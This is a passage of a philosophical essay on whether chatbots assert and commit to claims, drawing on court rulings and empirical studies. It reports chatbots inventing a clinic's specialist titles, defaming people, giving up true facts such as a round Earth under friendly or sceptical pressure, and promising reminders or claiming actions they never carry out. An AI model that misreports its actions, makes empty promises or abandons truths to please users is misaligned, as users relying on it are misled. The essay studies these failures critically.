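Philosophers call this proxy assertion. The machine produces the words on behalf of a principal, the person or organization that makes the claim and has to answer for it. If a council puts up a sign saying "No lifeguard on duty", the council has told swimmers that there is no lifeguard, and the sign doesn't need to believe anything. Philip Nickel defended a view of this kind in 2013. Löhr's *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* quotes him as calling it "absurd" to hold a computer system accountable for a promise or assertion. In Nickel's view, responsibility lies with people or companies, or else with nobody. Green and Michel likewise think that text generators perform speech acts on behalf of the engineers who designed them.

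A company's spokesperson is also a proxy, but unlike the sign, she understands what she reads out, and she is lying if she knows it's false. So the proxy account implies that Air Canada was committed, but leaves open whether the chatbot was too.

Moffatt's case can't help much with that, because Air Canada didn't tell the tribunal what kind of chatbot it used. An employee may have written the misleading sentence, in which case the chatbot was much like a sign. A German case from May 2026 is a better test. In a judgment published by the consumer organization Verbraucherzentrale NRW, the Higher Regional Court in Hamm considered a cosmetic clinic run by two doctors known as Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick. When someone asked the clinic's chatbot whether the doctors were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, it said they were and offered an appointment. Neither doctor had the qualification, and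 when asked again, the chatbot gave them two specialist titles that don't exist.

The clinic's texts had never contained these claims. The clinic argued that the chatbot worked autonomously, by calculating probabilities, so no human had decided what it would answer. The judges accepted that nobody had decided on the individual answers. But the clinic had decided to use the chatbot and had set limits on it. After a complaint, it had also easily stopped the false answers by adding an instruction and a filter for the word "specialist". So the judges treated the chatbot as the clinic's technical means of communicating, and the false claims as the clinic's own.

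DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) takes the Canadian and German decisions as early signs that judges will treat a chatbot's statements like any other content on a company's website. Neither decision comes from a high court, and the clinic may still appeal. A 2025 California law already prevents defendants from arguing that an AI system "autonomously caused the harm".

The proxy account is consistent with all this if a principal only has to authorize the speaker and not each sentence. That seems reasonable, because employers routinely answer for statements they didn't approve. An airline is responsible for what its staff tell passengers at the desk, even when a clerk makes something up.

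### When nobody stands behind the answer

A service bot mostly talks about the company's own business, but a general-purpose chatbot talks about everything, and it is hard to believe that its developer asserts all of it. ChatGPT will give one user the best case for a tax and another the best case against it, and it makes different mistakes in different conversations. If OpenAI, its developer, asserted every answer, it would be committed to contradictory claims on almost every subject. The proxy account is even less plausible for a model that someone has downloaded and runs on her own laptop. The developer never sees the conversation, and if the user is the principal, the account implies that she is telling herself things she didn't know.

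Courts have disagreed about who is responsible for the output of general-purpose systems. In May 2025 a Georgia court dismissed radio host Mark Walters's defamation suit against OpenAI. Covington's *Georgia Court Dismisses Defamation Suit Against AI Developer OpenAI* (2025) explains that a journalist had asked ChatGPT to summarize a legal complaint, and the summary included a false claim that the complaint accused Walters of fraud and embezzlement. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025), the court relied on OpenAI's warnings that ChatGPT sometimes makes mistakes, and on the journalist's admission that he hadn't believed the summary. The clinic in Hamm also argued that everyone knows chatbots make mistakes, but the judges replied that many people trust a computer's answer more than a person's, and that the clinic would hardly have installed a chatbot if it expected customers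 to distrust it.

*全国首例生成式AI“幻觉”引发侵权之诉* (2026), a report in the Zhejiang legal newspaper 浙江法治报, describes a Chinese case from 2025 involving a chatbot's promise. A man named Liang asked the chatbot about applying to a university and got false information about one of its campuses. When he objected, the chatbot insisted that the campus existed and offered him 100,000 yuan if that was wrong. After he showed it the university's own admissions information, it conceded the error and advised him to sue at the Hangzhou Internet Court. He sued there for 9,999 yuan and lost.

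Sixth Tone, an English-language news site, quotes the court as saying that the AI "does not possess civil subject status", so it can't make legally binding expressions of intent. The court also refused to treat the promise as the company's, because the company had not used the chatbot to announce any such offer or shown any willingness to be bound by what it generated, and because Liang couldn't reasonably rely on a randomly generated promise. The promise therefore bound nobody, which is possible on Nickel's view.

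In LG München I (2026), a regional court in Munich ruled against Google over the AI-written summaries it shows with its search results, two of which had linked a pair of publishers to scams. The judges treated the summaries as Google's own statements because they organized the results in their own way and made claims that appeared on none of the linked pages. The judges added that if Google had to act only on obvious violations, some victims would have no remedy, since they couldn't sue the linked websites for something those websites had never published. *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026) reports that Google is set to appeal.

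The worry about victims is a good reason to hold Google liable, but it is poor evidence that Google asserted anything, because it concerns what would happen if nobody were held responsible. Judges can have excellent reasons to attribute a claim to a company even if nobody there has heard of the people the claim describes.

### A broken promise and a cold dinner

Some false answers do too little damage for anyone to sue, and Löhr thinks proxy accounts fail in those cases. A responsibility gap arises when people would normally look for someone to hold responsible, but no candidate is suitable. The idea comes from a 2004 article by Andreas Matthias, in which one example is a lift that learns from traffic in a building. It leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could neither predict nor control what the lift had learned.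 Critics reply that this is just an accident and nobody needs to be responsible for it.

Löhr argues that speech is different because it creates obligations to particular people. If Ann tells Ben that the bank is open on Sundays, she owes it to Ben, not to the whole town, to have a good reason for saying so. He can demand an explanation or apology from her in a way that a stranger can't.

Löhr then imagines a future version of Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, that keeps learning from its owner. If she orders chocolate and gets socks, Amazon owes her an apology. The proxy account works in this case, though Löhr adds that ordering through the assistant may involve no speech acts at all, any more than clicking a button does. But suppose she tells it to turn on the oven at six and comes home to a cold dinner, or it promises to buy a new product as soon as it goes on sale and doesn't. Amazon's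 technicians find nothing wrong and remind her that, according to the manual, the assistant would need time to learn. Löhr concludes that neither Amazon nor its engineers have broken a promise to her. The assistant itself looks like the best candidate for having broken the promise, but it doesn't seem capable of being responsible.

We must then either deny that such machines speak or widen our notion of responsibility to include them. Löhr prefers to widen it.

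The gap is less certain than Löhr suggests. Amazon could warn buyers about mistakes and still be answerable for them, as the owner of an excitable dog is after putting up a warning sign. Löhr also emphasizes that the assistant keeps learning after it is sold, whereas most current chatbots keep the same weights while people use them, even if they save notes about a user. But Löhr may need only the weaker claim that a company can't foresee what its chatbot will say. The Hamm judges answered that any careful clinic would have expected patients to ask about qualifications. Nobody could expect every question people ask a household assistant, though, so there probably are small failures that no company answers for.

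But there is a gap only if someone ought to answer for what the assistant said. If a weathervane sticks, nobody has to answer for the wrong reading. Löhr would reply that a promise makes no sense unless someone is bound by it. That is true of promises, but the dispute is about whether the assistant made one. The gap can't be evidence of a promise, because it exists only if the assistant made one.

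### Denying speech or widening responsibility

Löhr's main objection to denying that chatbots speak is that it would leave us no language to describe what they do. This seems exaggerated. People say that a cash machine refused their card, or that the satnav told them to turn left, without thinking that anybody refused or told them anything. The newspaper that reported Liang's case puts "promise" in quotation marks, and its readers can still follow the story. Fisher's phrase about "issuing propositional contents" would also work, though it is somewhat stiff.

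A more serious problem for denial is how to explain Liang's argument with the chatbot. He objected, the chatbot maintained its claim, he produced evidence, and it withdrew the claim. The chatbot responded to the content of his evidence, and describing the exchange as a man adjusting an unreliable instrument until it gives the right reading leaves that out.

How well the other option works depends on what responsibility has to include. A speaker can take responsibility for a claim by giving reasons for it when challenged and withdrawing it if those reasons fail, and the chatbot did something like that for Liang. But taking responsibility can also mean making good the damage, which the chatbot could not do because it did not have the 100,000 yuan. A wider notion of responsibility is therefore easier to defend for assertions than for promises. Löhr treats them together, but a speaker can withdraw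 a false claim just by saying so, while keeping a promise usually takes money, time or some control over what happens.

The law could supply the money. Companies can already own property and make binding promises, although they aren't people. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) mentions a plan Delaware officials unveiled in July 2026 to give corporate personhood to firms that run autonomously. Such a firm could presumably pay what it had promised. But a legislature can create one with a vote, and it would be odd if that vote also gave beliefs to the program running the firm. This is the same problem as in the two-towns case, with the legislature in place of the residents of Upton.

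Widening the notion of responsibility to include chatbots also creates a problem for the scorekeeping argument. People who do this can make step 3 true by decision. But step 1 was about the commitment that goes with meaning and believing something, and they have given no reason to think the widened notion is still the same one. Löhr could answer that concepts often grow to cover new cases without changing the subject. That's fair, but something about the chatbots has to make the extension natural, and the lack of anyone else to blame does not make it natural.

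Treating chatbots as responsible for what they tell customers also carries a practical danger, because it would make it much easier for companies to deny liability for their chatbots' advice, as Air Canada tried to do.

### Who gets the blame in experiments

People in experiments are more willing than judges to blame the machine. In *Can a Robot Lie?* (2021), the philosopher Markus Kneer asked participants to evaluate deceptive statements made by either a person or a robot. They were about as willing to say the robot had lied as they were to say the person had. They also thought the robot intended to deceive, and they blamed it about as much as the person.

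*Guilty Artificial Minds* (2021), by Michael Stuart and Kneer, tested whether people are only speaking loosely when they say that a robot knows something, as they do about cash machines. Its 513 participants read about a person, an organization or a robot that knowingly took a risk of causing serious harm. They judged the three similarly, and were willing to say that the robot knew about the risk. When given the chance to say that it "knew" only in a metaphorical sense, participants on the whole didn't take it.

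Blaming the machine may also reduce the blame placed on people. In *Playing the Blame Game with Robots* (2021), Kneer and Stuart gave 347 participants a story about an AI system that risked poisoning people by using a new fertilizer. Participants blamed the system more if they thought it had been reckless, and they were more likely to think so if it had greater computing abilities. The results suggested that as a system becomes more sophisticated, some of the blame shifts from its user to the system. An airline with a sophisticated chatbot might therefore be blamed less for the chatbot's false advice.

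Surprisingly, the 513 participants blamed the robot less when the risk led to harm than when nothing bad happened. Stuart and Kneer suggest that once there is a real victim, people sense the danger of excusing the humans responsible. If so, the participants' judgements about the robot depended partly on who ought to be held to account, as the Munich judges' reasoning did.

These findings are useful but limited. Only the study of lying was about speech, and none of the three studies covered promises. All of them came out before ChatGPT, so the participants were judging machines in stories, and most had probably never argued with a chatbot. They also had nothing at stake when they blamed a robot on a questionnaire, whereas Liang and Moffatt had something to gain by blaming the right party, and both went after the company.

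### What practice can show about step 3

According to step 3, scorekeepers properly treat some artificial systems as committed to things. Courts have attributed chatbots' statements to a company or to no one, but these rulings don't show that step 3 is false, because courts mainly decide who has to pay or stop doing something. When an airline clerk gives a passenger false advice, the airline may have to pay, but the clerk has still made an assertion. So a court can hold a company responsible for a chatbot's statement without deciding whether the chatbot also asserted it.

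The experiments seem to support step 3, but the participants could be wrong. In 1386 a court in Falaise, Normandy, had a sow executed for killing a child. Even if all the townspeople agreed that she deserved it, their agreement wouldn't have made her guilty of murder.

People can also follow the rules of a practice correctly when its target believes nothing. In admiralty courts, lawyers sue ships by name, and a court can have a ship arrested and sold to pay a debt. The lawyers are following the rules correctly, but nobody concludes that the ship has beliefs or intentions. This is a problem for a defender of step 3 who takes "properly" to mean only "correctly, by the standards of the practice".

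The defender can reply that nobody asks a ship for reasons, whereas Liang challenged the chatbot's claims, listened to its defence and accepted its withdrawal before he sued the company, and that this treatment is what matters. He argued with the chatbot to learn the truth about the campus, and turned to the company for money. This fairly describes two records, one for the chatbot and one for the company, but it doesn't show that the chatbot's was a proper one. Somebody from Netherby would say that arguing with the chatbot was as much a waste of time as arguing with a timetable.

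In one American case, the two sides disagree about whether a chatbot is a reliable source about itself. Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, is suing Google, alleging that its AI products falsely accused him of sexual assault and other crimes. In *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026), the Delaware Superior Court refused to dismiss the suit but did not decide whether Google is liable. Starbuck relies partly on the AI's answers about itself, including that it had given false statements about him to 2,843,917 users and had a "deliberate, engineered bias". Google replies that nobody should trust these admissions, since Starbuck's whole complaint is that the AI makes things up.

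Both sides are arguing, as scorekeepers would, about whether the AI is entitled to its claims. Starbuck's position isn't absurd, because someone who has lied can still confess honestly. Claims Journal reports that Judge Meghan Adams declined to rule out at this stage that the AI "can review and understand its own programming". The lawyers can investigate whether it can. If they find that it had no access to any record of its users, its figure of 2,843,917 is worthless as testimony, however seriously everyone in the courtroom has taken it.

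## A chatbot asked to defend an opinion: does it keep track of its own commitments?

It is hard to credit a chatbot with commitments that disappear as soon as somebody objects, however seriously people take its claims. Muhammad tested for this problem in a short conversation with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet in November 2025, asking it for 150 to 200 words on whether governments should ban AI boyfriends and girlfriends. Claude opposed a ban and favoured regulation, such as age limits and data protection. Muhammad read the answer as a set of commitments and then challenged it in two ways.

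In one challenge, Muhammad changed the vocabulary, asking Claude to reconsider its position in terms of "emotional dependency", "manipulative targeting" and "commodification of intimacy". Claude replied that these concerns strengthened the case for regulation but not for a ban, since governments regulate social media and dating apps without banning them. In the other challenge, Muhammad stipulated that long-term studies show AI companions making social withdrawal and mental health significantly worse. Claude agreed that this would "directly contradict" the benefits it had described, and said that severe and widespread harm would make a ban easier to defend.

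| Label | Commitment | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| C1 | Adults should generally be free to choose their relationships and technologies | unrevised, though Claude said the finding would weaken the idea that their choices are informed |
| C2 | AI companions can give "genuine comfort" and help isolated people | Claude acknowledged a conflict with the finding but never withdrew the claim |
| C3 | There are real risks, including dependency, withdrawal and exploitation | Claude restated it more strongly in C5 to C7 |
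| C4 | A ban would be disproportionate, so governments should regulate | survived the new vocabulary, then gave way to C4′ |
| C5 | Dependency can harm users' ability to form real relationships | new with the moral vocabulary |
| C6 | Manipulative targeting for profit is a serious risk that exploits loneliness | new with the moral vocabulary |
| C7 | It is troubling for companies to profit from manufactured emotional bonds | new with the moral vocabulary |
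| C4′ | A ban may be justified if the harm is serious, widespread and impossible to reduce; otherwise governments should regulate | new with the contrary finding |

Muhammad concludes that the answers were coherent but that Claude mostly described what a revision would involve instead of making one. Claude never said that its claim about comfort was false. It talked about what would follow "if the data showed" harm, so it was unclear whether Claude still stood by C2.

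This seems a little harsh. C2 says only that companions *can* give comfort. Whisky can comfort a lonely man and leave him lonelier after a year, so the finding doesn't strictly contradict C2, and Claude arguably conceded too much. It was also reasonable for Claude to say "if" about a finding that Muhammad had made up. Muhammad answers that Claude used its caution to describe defeat without accepting it. Claude could indeed have said, "Granting that, I take it back," but C4′ is a real change of position.

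The vocabulary test depends on Muhammad's view that exploitation counts in favour of a ban. Many people think casinos exploit addicts but want governments to regulate them rather than ban them. As with Ben and Cara, the score depends partly on what the scorekeeper believes.

This was one conversation with one model, and Muhammad didn't repeat it or try it on people. Muhammad accepts that many people would hedge in the same way, but replies that others can later hold them to what they said. That may be true, but three questions in one conversation can't test it.

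### Giving way under pressure

Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026), in *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, pushed much harder, and on claims that leave little room for reasonable doubt: that the Earth is round, that evolution is true, that the Moon landings happened, that Madrid is the capital of Spain and that 2 + 2 = 4. In each conversation, the user asserted the opposite and, once the model rejected this, tried up to 20 moves of four kinds. Some appealed to friendship and trust, and some argued that a system trained on text can't really know anything. Others turned the model's concessions against it or criticized its way of arguing. None gave evidence about the claim itself. The researchers counted a model as capitulating if it endorsed the falsehood or openly suspended judgement.

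All eight models available in October 2025 gave in, typically within three to eight turns. The researchers then tested eight successors in February 2026, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview. Some of these resisted the appeals to friendship that had worked on earlier models, but they all gave in eventually, mostly to the sceptical arguments. They conceded first that their confidence was only a product of training, then that this was also true of their confidence in particular facts, and finally abandoned the fact in question.

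Sokol and colleagues ran each conversation five times and counted a single capitulation as enough, so their results show that chatbots capitulate but not how often. They didn't test people, and newer models have come out since.

Giving way is sometimes right, because speakers who can't answer a fair challenge lose their entitlement to the claim. The models tended to hold on while they had a rebuttal and withdraw when they ran out. But these challenges were hardly fair. Friendship is no reason to doubt that Madrid is the capital of Spain. "You only learned that from text" would count equally against almost everything a model says, including that Barcelona is in Spain. A competent speaker could reply, "I can't answer your argument, but two and two are still four," whereas the models gave up a particular claim because of a general doubt.

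The models may also have been playing along. After agreeing that the Earth was flat, GPT-4o described a sun circling overhead like a lamp, which sounds more like a story than a change of mind. Sokol and colleagues excluded answers that were openly hypothetical, but they can't rule out that a model was pretending without saying so. If GPT-4o was telling a story, it may never have withdrawn its claim that the Earth is round, though it should have made clear to the user that it was telling one.

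### Taking back a mistake and what rests on it

A speaker can also fail by sticking to a claim she should take back. Yang and Jia (2025), in *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, studied wrong answers that conflict with what the same model says elsewhere. For example, a model may name Hillary Clinton as a politician born in New York City, but answer correctly in a separate conversation that she was born in Chicago. They collected such answers from three small models, let each model continue after its answer, and counted how often it took the answer back without prompting.

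Llama 3.1 8B did best, retracting 26% of the wrong answers to one set of questions and 15% to another. Olmo 2 7B retracted 13% and 1.5%. When the models did retract an answer, it was usually wrong, so they weren't retracting at random. (Signals inside the models also predicted when they would retract, but the states behind a model's words raise questions of their own.)

Yang and Jia left out reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, because these models often correct themselves along the way. Such corrections are useful, but they aren't quite retractions, because they come before the model has given anyone an answer.

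Retracting a mistake involves both admitting it and withdrawing the conclusions that rested on it. *Clarification Is Not Correction* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes how an assistant can do the first without the second. A user asks for help with a memo for "tomorrow's review", which the assistant assumes is a board meeting. The user explains that the memo is for engineers who want to know why a product launch failed. The assistant acknowledges this and adds the causes, but the memo still reads as if it were meant to impress directors.

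Lin and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash on writing, planning and coding tasks of this kind. Pro succeeded on 43% of tasks when the ambiguous request came first and 50% when the clarification came first, while Flash succeeded on 46% and 55%. Scores for traces of the abandoned assumption were about twice as high in coding as in writing, probably because an early guess in a program affects everything built on it. Gemini 2.5 Pro graded all the answers, including its own, and the order of information may matter for other reasons. But explicitly cancelling the old assumption reduced the traces, which suggests that these models can remove the consequences of a mistake but often don't.

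### Promises with nothing behind them

Some commitments concern what the speaker will do, and these are easier to check. A chatbot that says "I will remind you tomorrow" usually can't, because it won't run again until the user writes. In *Empty Commitments*, Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026) gave models 293 requests such as "Remind me to pay rent tomorrow morning." Four small models that anyone can download, including Gemma 4 12B and Qwen3.5 9B, had no tools and no information about whether they would run again. In 45.9% of their replies, they promised something impossible or claimed to have done something they hadn't. OpenAI's much stronger GPT-6.1 Sol did so in 4.4% of its replies, though it also graded all the replies, including its own.

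A person can make a promise without knowing that it is impossible to keep. A man who says he'll phone his mother tonight, not knowing that the lines are down, has still promised to phone her. The small models failed partly because of similar ignorance, since telling them that they ran only when the user wrote cut the failures nearly in half.

Ignorance is a weaker excuse when a model has a tool for setting reminders. Tang and colleagues found that every model, including GPT-6.1 Sol, sometimes made a promise and then didn't use the tool that would have let it keep that promise. When the small models had this tool, telling them about their situation made no difference. A user who relies on such a promise has as much reason to complain as the baker's customer.

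### Sounding sure and sounding doubtful

A speaker can also commit herself to more than she is entitled to by wording a claim too strongly. "Some studies suggest that poor sleep may impair memory" is easy to defend. "Without question, poor sleep destroys the brain's capacity to learn" is much harder to defend, and anyone who believes it may draw conclusions that the evidence doesn't support. Bakhshi (2026), in *Saying More Than They Know*, uses Brandom's idea of entitlement to argue that language models do this systematically.

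Bakhshi compared 75 essays by experts, 75 by other people and 75 by four models: GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. A language model marked three kinds of feature in each essay, which Bakhshi counted per sentence:

- ρ, rhetorical devices, such as groups of three parallel phrases
- ε_p, "performed" hesitancy, which sounds cautious without saying what is uncertain
- ε_g, genuine signs of how far a claim goes, such as "may" or "some studies suggest"

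The main score combines them:

δ = (ρ × ε_p) / (ε_g + 1).

It averaged 0.017 for the models, 0.009 for the experts and 0.012 for the other people. The models used groups of three nearly twice as often as the experts and showed about twice as much performed hesitancy as either human group. Bakhshi found no significant differences between the four models.

This tells us something about style, but the score doesn't measure whether the evidence supports a claim, so an essay would get the same score if everything in it were true and well supported. Genuine caution hardly affects the score either, because the average for ε_g ran from 0.18 to 0.28, which only changes the denominator from about 1.18 to 1.28. Bakhshi also didn't check the marking against human readers, and the prompt told the models to engage honestly with uncertainty, which may have changed how they hedged.

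The extra show of hesitancy is more interesting than the rhetoric because it fits Muhammad's complaint about Claude. If an essay keeps calling an issue complex without saying which of its claims is in doubt, a reader can't tell what the writer would have to defend.

### Who keeps score on whom

In Brandom's account, speakers also keep score on one another, and *Asymmetric Communication* denies that language models do. According to the paper, only people enforce standards of correctness on a model's output and answer for it, and the output has no standing in a conversation until people take it up. The paper holds that this will stay true however capable models become.

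Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue*, built a debating system in which models do something very like scorekeeping. Each debater has a record of commitments. A model labels every sentence as one of six moves: making a claim, asking why, giving a reason, raising a question, conceding or retracting. Claims and reasons go onto the speaker's record. A concession adds the opponent's claim to it, and a retraction removes a claim. The model also judges whether two differently worded sentences make the same claim, to avoid duplicate entries. A debate ends early if a debater concedes the opponent's original claim or withdraws their own.

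Thirteen students used this system to debate healthcare, immigration and welfare, without knowing whether their opponent was another student or a model. GPT-4o kept the students' records. A student could therefore make a claim, be asked for reasons by one machine, and have another record how the exchange went. The researchers wrote the instructions and took the rules from an existing theory of argument, though human umpires also usually apply rules they didn't invent.

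Readers found all nine versions of the models (GPT-4o, Grok 3 and Mistral Medium) more persuasive than any of the students, but a student came first under the formal rules. That ranking needs some caution because each model judged whether it had conceded, so it could avoid losing by never saying that it had. The models are also old by now.

Llama 3.1 8B, an even weaker model, struggled to keep a simpler record. *StateWise* (2026) describes a test in which a user set constraints on the model's answers and sometimes withdrew them. The model followed 89% of the current constraints at the first turn but only 65% by the eighth. In 11% of turns after a change, it still followed a constraint the user had withdrawn. When the researchers asked it to list the current constraints before answering, its list was right 0.3% of the time and its answers got worse.

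So a model can follow most of a record that it can't write down. This fits Brandom's view that people follow norms in practice before they can state them. Still, it is a poor way to keep track of which claims each speaker has taken back.

*Asymmetric Communication* would set all these results aside. Its test for undertaking commitments is "positional". A speaker must hold a position in a practice whose members can challenge and sanction one another, and must bear the consequences of losing an entitlement. According to the paper, the test is designed so that no behaviour could show that a system has such a position, but then a model's mistakes can't show that it lacks one either.

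The paper calls this standing something "conferred within human scorekeeping". If so, people could presumably confer it on a model, as the residents of Upton seem to have done. To show that the residents are mistaken, the paper would have to identify something the chatbot lacks, but it has already said that standing isn't a capacity a system can have or lack. It leaves open whether future institutions could give machines this standing. That concession is sensible, but it makes the asymmetry sound more like a description of Netherby's practices than a permanent feature of machines.

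### In the game without playing it

The philosopher Pete Wolfendale, who describes himself as a "card-carrying inferentialist", looks for a role for chatbots between taking part and merely prompting others to take part. A blog post about his view, *LLMs are "in the game, even if they’re not strictly playing it"*, takes its title from his words. He accepts that current models have no beliefs, intentions or stable view of the world, but denies that what they write is meaningless. He compares it to a rumour, which people can understand, doubt and trace to its source even if nobody in particular meant it in its current form.

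The comparison with a rumour works quite well for an essay a model has written, but less well for a conversation, because nobody can ask a rumour to explain itself. According to the post, people differ from current models because others can ask them for reasons and change their minds. But models also give reasons and revise their answers when asked, so the difference must be in how well they do it or in whether the change lasts.

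Wolfendale suggests why language models might be bad at keeping track of their commitments in *Computation and its Connotations*, a review of Leif Weatherby's book *Language Machines*. He distinguishes what a claim implies from what it connotes. "That's strange" and "that's queer" can imply the same things but call up very different associations. He thinks language models learn implications and associations together without separating them, and that this is why they have generally been better at keeping a consistent style than at staying logically consistent.

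This would help explain how a model could accept that the Earth is flat for the sake of friendship. Agreeing with people is associated with being their friend, but friendship implies nothing about the shape of the Earth. Wolfendale speculates that reasoning models are learning to distinguish what is associated with a claim from what follows from it, partly because developers train them on problems with checkable answers. The models from February 2026 resisted appeals to friendship better, which fits his suggestion, although other changes in their training could also explain it.

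He also says that when a trained parrot squawks "That's red!", it gives its hearers the option of making that claim themselves. Claude's opinion about AI companions could give people the same option. Someone who repeats it at a dinner party has made the claim herself and will have to defend it. That describes people who use a chatbot to find something to say, but not people who argue with it, because they treat the chatbot as having already made the claim.

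### Can only the committed be inconsistent?

A defender of machine commitment might reply that anyone who cites this evidence to accuse a chatbot of inconsistency has already admitted that it has commitments, because only something with commitments can contradict itself. On this view, the parrot that said "red" and then "green" at the same card didn't contradict itself, because it had no commitments.

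This doesn't follow, because sentences can be inconsistent even if nobody is committed to them. Two entries in an encyclopedia can contradict each other, and the encyclopedia believes neither. A critic can also treat a chatbot as committed for the sake of argument, as Muhammad did, and then see whether doing so makes sense of the chatbot's behavior.

But inconsistency is also weak evidence against commitment. Ann was committed to incompatible claims about Dora and the bridge. If people lost their commitments by contradicting themselves, nobody could catch them in a contradiction.

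How a speaker responds when someone points out the conflict matters more. If a man says that a shop is open and also that it's closed, and shrugs when someone mentions this, it is hard to say that he has told anyone anything about the shop. Most of the models in these tests did better. Claude recognized the conflict and changed its policy. Even the models that stopped saying the Earth is round did so partly because the user had shown that this claim conflicted with something they had conceded. They gave up the wrong claim, but a system unaffected by contradictions could have made every concession and kept saying that the Earth was round.

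## One model in two conversations: whose beliefs does the score record?

To catch a chatbot contradicting itself, a scorekeeper has to know that the same speaker made both claims, because two speakers who contradict each other are only disagreeing. With language models, it is often unclear whether the speaker is the same. Suppose a ferry company and a bus company both install assistants built on the same model, and each company tells its assistant, in hidden instructions, whom it works for. Ann asks the ferry company's assistant about the cleanest way across the bay. It says that the ferry pollutes less than the bus, and it defends this claim when she objects. Ben asks the bus company's assistant, which denies that the ferry pollutes less and defends its answer just as well.

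In the scorekeeping model, a scorekeeper K adds these claims to C_K(S), the commitments K attributes to a speaker S. If both assistants are the same speaker, S is committed to incompatible claims and isn't entitled to either. If they are two speakers, each can keep its entitlement until somebody raises a good objection. So K has to decide what S stands for before scoring anything. S could be the trained network, the single conversation, the character the model is playing or the company.

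### The network and the conversation

The philosopher David Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* (2025), argues that the thing people talk to isn't the model. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, list three of his reasons. A model, understood as a design plus a set of weights, is an abstract object that might never run on any machine. It doesn't change during a conversation, whereas the thing people talk to seems to. It also behaves so differently across conversations that no single set of beliefs fits it.

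The last reason matters most to a scorekeeper. Like a single page for the developer, a single page for the network would list many claims alongside their denials, and the network would be entitled to hardly any of them. Arguing with the model wouldn't remove the contradictions either, because the weights normally stay the same whatever a user says. If S is the network, step 3 looks false for claims like the one about the ferry. It might still hold for claims the model makes in nearly every conversation, such as the claim that Paris is the capital of France, but those would make a very short record for a speaker.

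A particular computer is no better a candidate for the believer. Beckmann and Butlin explain that a company may use a computer in New York for one reply and a computer in Texas for the next reply in the same conversation, and that a single chip can work on many conversations at once.

Chalmers settles on what he calls a thread, a series of processing steps in which each step takes over the conversation's history from the one before. A bank can likewise move a customer's records from one computer to another without closing her account. On this view Ann and Ben spoke to two different speakers who disagree about ferries. This makes step 3 much easier to defend, since the page opens with the first message and the speaker can defend or withdraw whatever is on it. But such speakers don't last long. If Ann opens a new conversation the next day to complain, she is complaining to somebody who has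 never said anything about ferries. (Some companies save notes about a user and add them to later conversations, which arguably makes the thread longer.)

The philosopher Jonathan Birch thinks even the thread is an illusion. According to Beckmann and Butlin, he argues that only the transcript and the similarity of the weights connect each processing step to the next, and that this is too little to make a lasting speaker. They reply that he overlooks how attention works. As the network processes each token, it stores lists of numbers that later steps can use. In Llama 3 70B, a fairly small model, the step that processes the 101st token can draw on 8 × 80 × 100 = 64,000 links to earlier positions, each carrying 128 numbers.

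Some of what these links carry resembles a plan. Researchers gave Claude the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and asked for a second line that rhymed. A representation of "rabbit" was active before Claude began the second line, which ended in "a starving rabbit". If a different model took over after "His hunger", it would have those words but not the plan. Beckmann and Butlin suggest it might write "His hunger grew into a lifelong habit" instead. They conclude that when a company switches models in the middle of a conversation, one mind replaces another, whereas Chalmers thinks the same thread continues.

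Chalmers seems to have the better view for keeping score. If the first model told Ann that the ferry pollutes less, she can still challenge the claim after the switch, and the second model will defend it or take it back as its own. But if Beckmann and Butlin are right about minds, the commitment has outlasted the believer. Step 1 can't accommodate this, because it treats believing as a kind of commitment. Brandom would presumably deny that stored numbers determine who believes what, so the example won't persuade him, but it does show how much anyone who thinks those numbers matter would have to give up to accept step 1.

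Chalmers doesn't claim that threads are full believers. *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (Congdon 2025) quotes passages in which he says that a system has a quasi-belief if we can interpret its behaviour as that of a believer. He leaves open whether this amounts to belief, and admits that quasi-beliefs are "cheap", since a robot vacuum cleaner with a map of the flat has them too. If the speakers were threads and what they had were quasi-beliefs, step 4 would be true, but we wouldn't need the scorekeeping argument to reach it.

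### The character being played

Murray Shanahan prefers to describe chatbots as playing roles, an idea he set out with Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds in *Role Play with Large Language Models* (2023). A network trained on text by all sorts of people can continue the words of any of them. A chatbot's "I" therefore belongs to a character the network is producing, much as the "I" spoken by an actor playing Macbeth belongs to Macbeth, not the actor.

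One of their examples is a game of twenty questions in which the chatbot has to think of an object. A person would pick something and stick to it. The chatbot only has to give answers that fit its earlier ones, and when the user gives up, it names some object that fits them all. If the user has the software generate that last reply again, it may name a different object. A scorekeeper would record the claim to have an object in mind, and would be right to complain if the answers didn't fit together, but there may never have been any particular object. (A model that reasons in writing first could choose one there and keep to it, provided the software lets it see that reasoning on later turns.)

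If S is the character, then step 3 is true in the way that it's true of Macbeth, who is answerable for Duncan's murder within the play. Step 4 would then say that some artificial characters believe things as Macbeth believes the witches, which gives us no new believers outside the fiction. The comparison is imperfect because an actor has opinions of his own when he isn't performing, while nobody knows of a time when the network isn't playing a character. Shanahan (2025), in *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being*, asks what selfhood could be for such a system and ends with "something like emptiness, in the Buddhist sense". On that view, a scorekeeper would have no one to attribute the commitments to.

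Beckmann and Butlin think some of these characters are more solid than this suggests. They draw on *The Assistant Axis* (2026), in which researchers had three models play 275 roles and averaged each model's internal activity in each role. Four dimensions accounted for 70% of the variation between roles in Gemma 2 27B, while Llama 3.3 70B required 19. The main dimension ran from roles like ghost and demon to roles like teacher and librarian, which resemble the helpful assistant that developers train models to be.

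The researchers could also shift a model's internal activity along this dimension. When Llama 3.3 70B was playing an engineer, they asked whether it was a large language model. It said that it was, "but I'm also an engineer". After they shifted its activity away from the assistant, it said that it was not a language model. The first answer resembles an actor breaking off to answer a question from the audience honestly. The second suggests that the first came from the assistant character and not from somebody behind it.

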